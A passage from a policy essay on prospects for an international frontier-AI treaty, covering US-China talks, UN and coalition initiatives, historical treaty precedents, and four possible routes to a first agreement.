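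Xi called for shared rules and technical standards in Shanghai in July, and China is building the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 29 signatories. Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which sounds more like help with technology than supervision of developers. The United States has more support for its approach, at least on paper, since 34 other countries joined it in a June statement on growth through AI.

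The UN dialogue is the only one of these forums with all 193 member states. It will meet again in New York in May 2027, but Tanner and colleagues note that the General Assembly has authorised no sessions after that. Secretary-General António Guterres, who has pushed hardest for a framework, leaves office at the end of 2026.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

A treaty on frontier AI would matter most if it bound the United States and China, and their leaders have discussed AI at three meetings this year. In Beijing in May, Trump said he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on guardrails (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They did not reach a formal AI agreement,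 according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

Before the third meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The testing protocol covers a similar subject, but exchanging methods does not commit either government to using them. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

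Bessent said after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for AI to stay under human control but mentions no military promise. This understanding is a poor basis for inspections because it was only spoken and only one government describes it.

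The incident channel is the most concrete result, but it is still vague. Public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Relations could also worsen before anyone uses it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened limits on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists these curbs among the strains on the relationship. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

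### Who supports standards, and who supports sharing

Many people at AI companies have asked governments for limits. In September 2025, senior staff and founders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among more than 200 public figures who called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). Governments have less than a month left and are far from agreeing on them. Other executives disagree with the call for limits. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the September G20 meeting that authorities should not regulate "theoretical and hypothetical harm".

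| Who | Common standards for developers | Sharing money between countries |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Rejects global regulation but will compare testing methods with China | Opposes related taxes on American companies |
| Chinese government | Calls for shared rules and technical standards | Offers cooperation, with no payment formula |
| The 21 countries and the European Commission | Want mandatory tests and perhaps a new body | Want wider access to expertise, with no payment formula |
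| British government | Wants common principles and independent checks | Not among the reported aims of its compact |
| Governments in the UN consultations | Ranked safety below capacity-building | Want help to build capacity |
| Leading developers | Many senior staff want limits | Have proposed mainly national taxes and funds |

Standards therefore have many supporters, but the American government is not among them. Revenue sharing has almost no organised support. Poorer governments have asked for training, computing power and access, and Guterres wants guaranteed access for developing countries, but none of the texts above obliges anyone to pay. A country like C may be asking for these things because it thinks it can get them.

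### How quickly states can write a treaty

Governments discussed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, for 13 years before agreeing on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. If talks on frontier AI started in January 2027 and went at the same pace, drafting would begin in 2040. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as assumed earlier, a threshold proposed when talks began would by then be about 1.6 million times too high.

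A disaster can greatly speed up treaty-making. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires states to warn others of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. It entered into force on 27 October 1986. The drafters were quick partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on the subject in 1985.

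However, the convention required very little. States promised to report accidents at civilian sites, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons remained voluntary. Governments did not agree on a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on peer review. If AI followed this pattern, a duty to report incidents could come within months of a disaster, and a duty to test models might take most of a decade.

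### The case against negotiating in advance

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Leicht doubts that states will agree on meaningful rules before something goes wrong. One of his reasons is that the United States needs little from other countries. It could require tests through its own laws, and it has no domestic standard that it wants others to copy. He also argues that China cannot lead without American support, because countries that followed it would risk losing access to American chips and models. Both the United States and China would have to expose secrets to inspectors. Other countries have little to bargain with, and any limits they propose may look like an attempt to catch up.

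Leicht also thinks that governments differ too much in how seriously they take AI. When the US announced its AI Diffusion Framework, which put countries into three tiers for access to chips, he expected India and the EU to contest their placement, but he saw little sign that they had noticed what was at stake. Each time a government does start to take AI seriously, its priorities change. The EU's AI Act began as product regulation and nearly collapsed when national leaders realised that AI mattered to their economies.

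The events of 2026 support his view of the United States but count against his view of the middle powers. Trump rejected global regulation outright. The leaders of Germany, Canada and Singapore signed a call for mandatory testing, which they probably would not have done if they were still paying little attention to AI. The AI Act also survived its crisis, so a shift in priorities can damage an agreement without ending it.

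His claim that the United States needs little from others also looks too strong. Bessent himself complained that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. An American law cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing such a model, but an agreement with China might. Bessent concluded that American companies should keep their lead, but that would not stop attackers from using models that are already good enough for their purposes.

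### Four routes to a first agreement

The 21 countries could start by themselves and let others join later. They already agree on testing, and they wouldn't have to wait for the US Senate. But most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so rules for the group's own developers would cover few of them. The group would have to use its markets as leverage by refusing to buy untested models. Its other source of leverage is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but the Netherlands is unlikely to cut off American customers over a testing rule. This route could produce a good treaty text and a working inspectorate, but no one knows whether the United States would then join, ignore it or retaliate.

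An agreement that begins with the United States and China would cover most frontier AI development at once. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is an encouraging precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had negotiated on and off since 1958, and they finished in under two weeks in Moscow once they left underground nuclear tests out of the ban, which they could not check because they disagreed about inspections. The treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each country could detect from a distance. The US Senate consented by 80 votes to 19 two months later, and more than 100 countries signed within months. France and China refused and went on testing in the air.

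A similar AI agreement might begin with incident reports and test certificates for models sold to the public, and leave out secret projects. It would suit A and B much better than C, because A and B, as rivals worried about each other, would have no particular reason to add payments for everyone else, and C would be joining a text it had not helped to write.

A UN convention would give C that chance, but it would be hard to choose a decision rule for the talks. Requiring consensus would let any large power stall them, as happened with autonomous weapons, while under majority voting the states that matter may stay away. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons after a few weeks of negotiation. It has been in force since January 2021, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined. An AI convention adopted over American and Chinese objections would probably be negotiated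 as quickly and be just as limited, though it might still set up a fund or help C's regulators.

The remaining route is to prepare for a crisis. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that lasting rules may emerge only when inaction has become worse than coordination. They imagine financial markets frozen by a chain of AI failures, autonomous weapons that cross a red line, or a failure that exposes how little control people have. They add that crises usually activate existing arrangements, so governments should write treaties in advance, connect their experts and open private diplomatic channels.

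Leicht starts from a more pessimistic view but gives similar advice. He wants short proposals that exhausted leaders could adopt at two in the morning, with each clause able to work even if they reject the rest. He also warns that settlements made under pressure can be disastrous, as the Treaty of Versailles was.

A crisis may not produce a treaty. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but nearly seven years after the pandemic began, the Pandemic Agreement still isn't open for signature because governments disagree about sharing benefits. WHO members also had no text ready and didn't start negotiating until the pandemic's second year. In an AI crisis, governments might blame each other's developers, or a government might switch off its own models, as the US government did in June 2026, and decide it doesn't need foreign partners. Some disasters could also be too large to learn from, which is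 the best reason to keep trying the other routes.

Preparation takes little effort, though, and does not compete with those routes. An incident-reporting clause written for the Manchester Compact could be used in the US-China channel and also kept ready for later. A US president acting alone could accept that clause within days. Tests would need a statute, so a draft bill should be ready too. Payments would need money from Congress, and legislators will not be thinking about that in the week after a disaster. But A would want as many signatures as possible that week, including C's, so C's ministers may never have a better moment to present a payment schedule.
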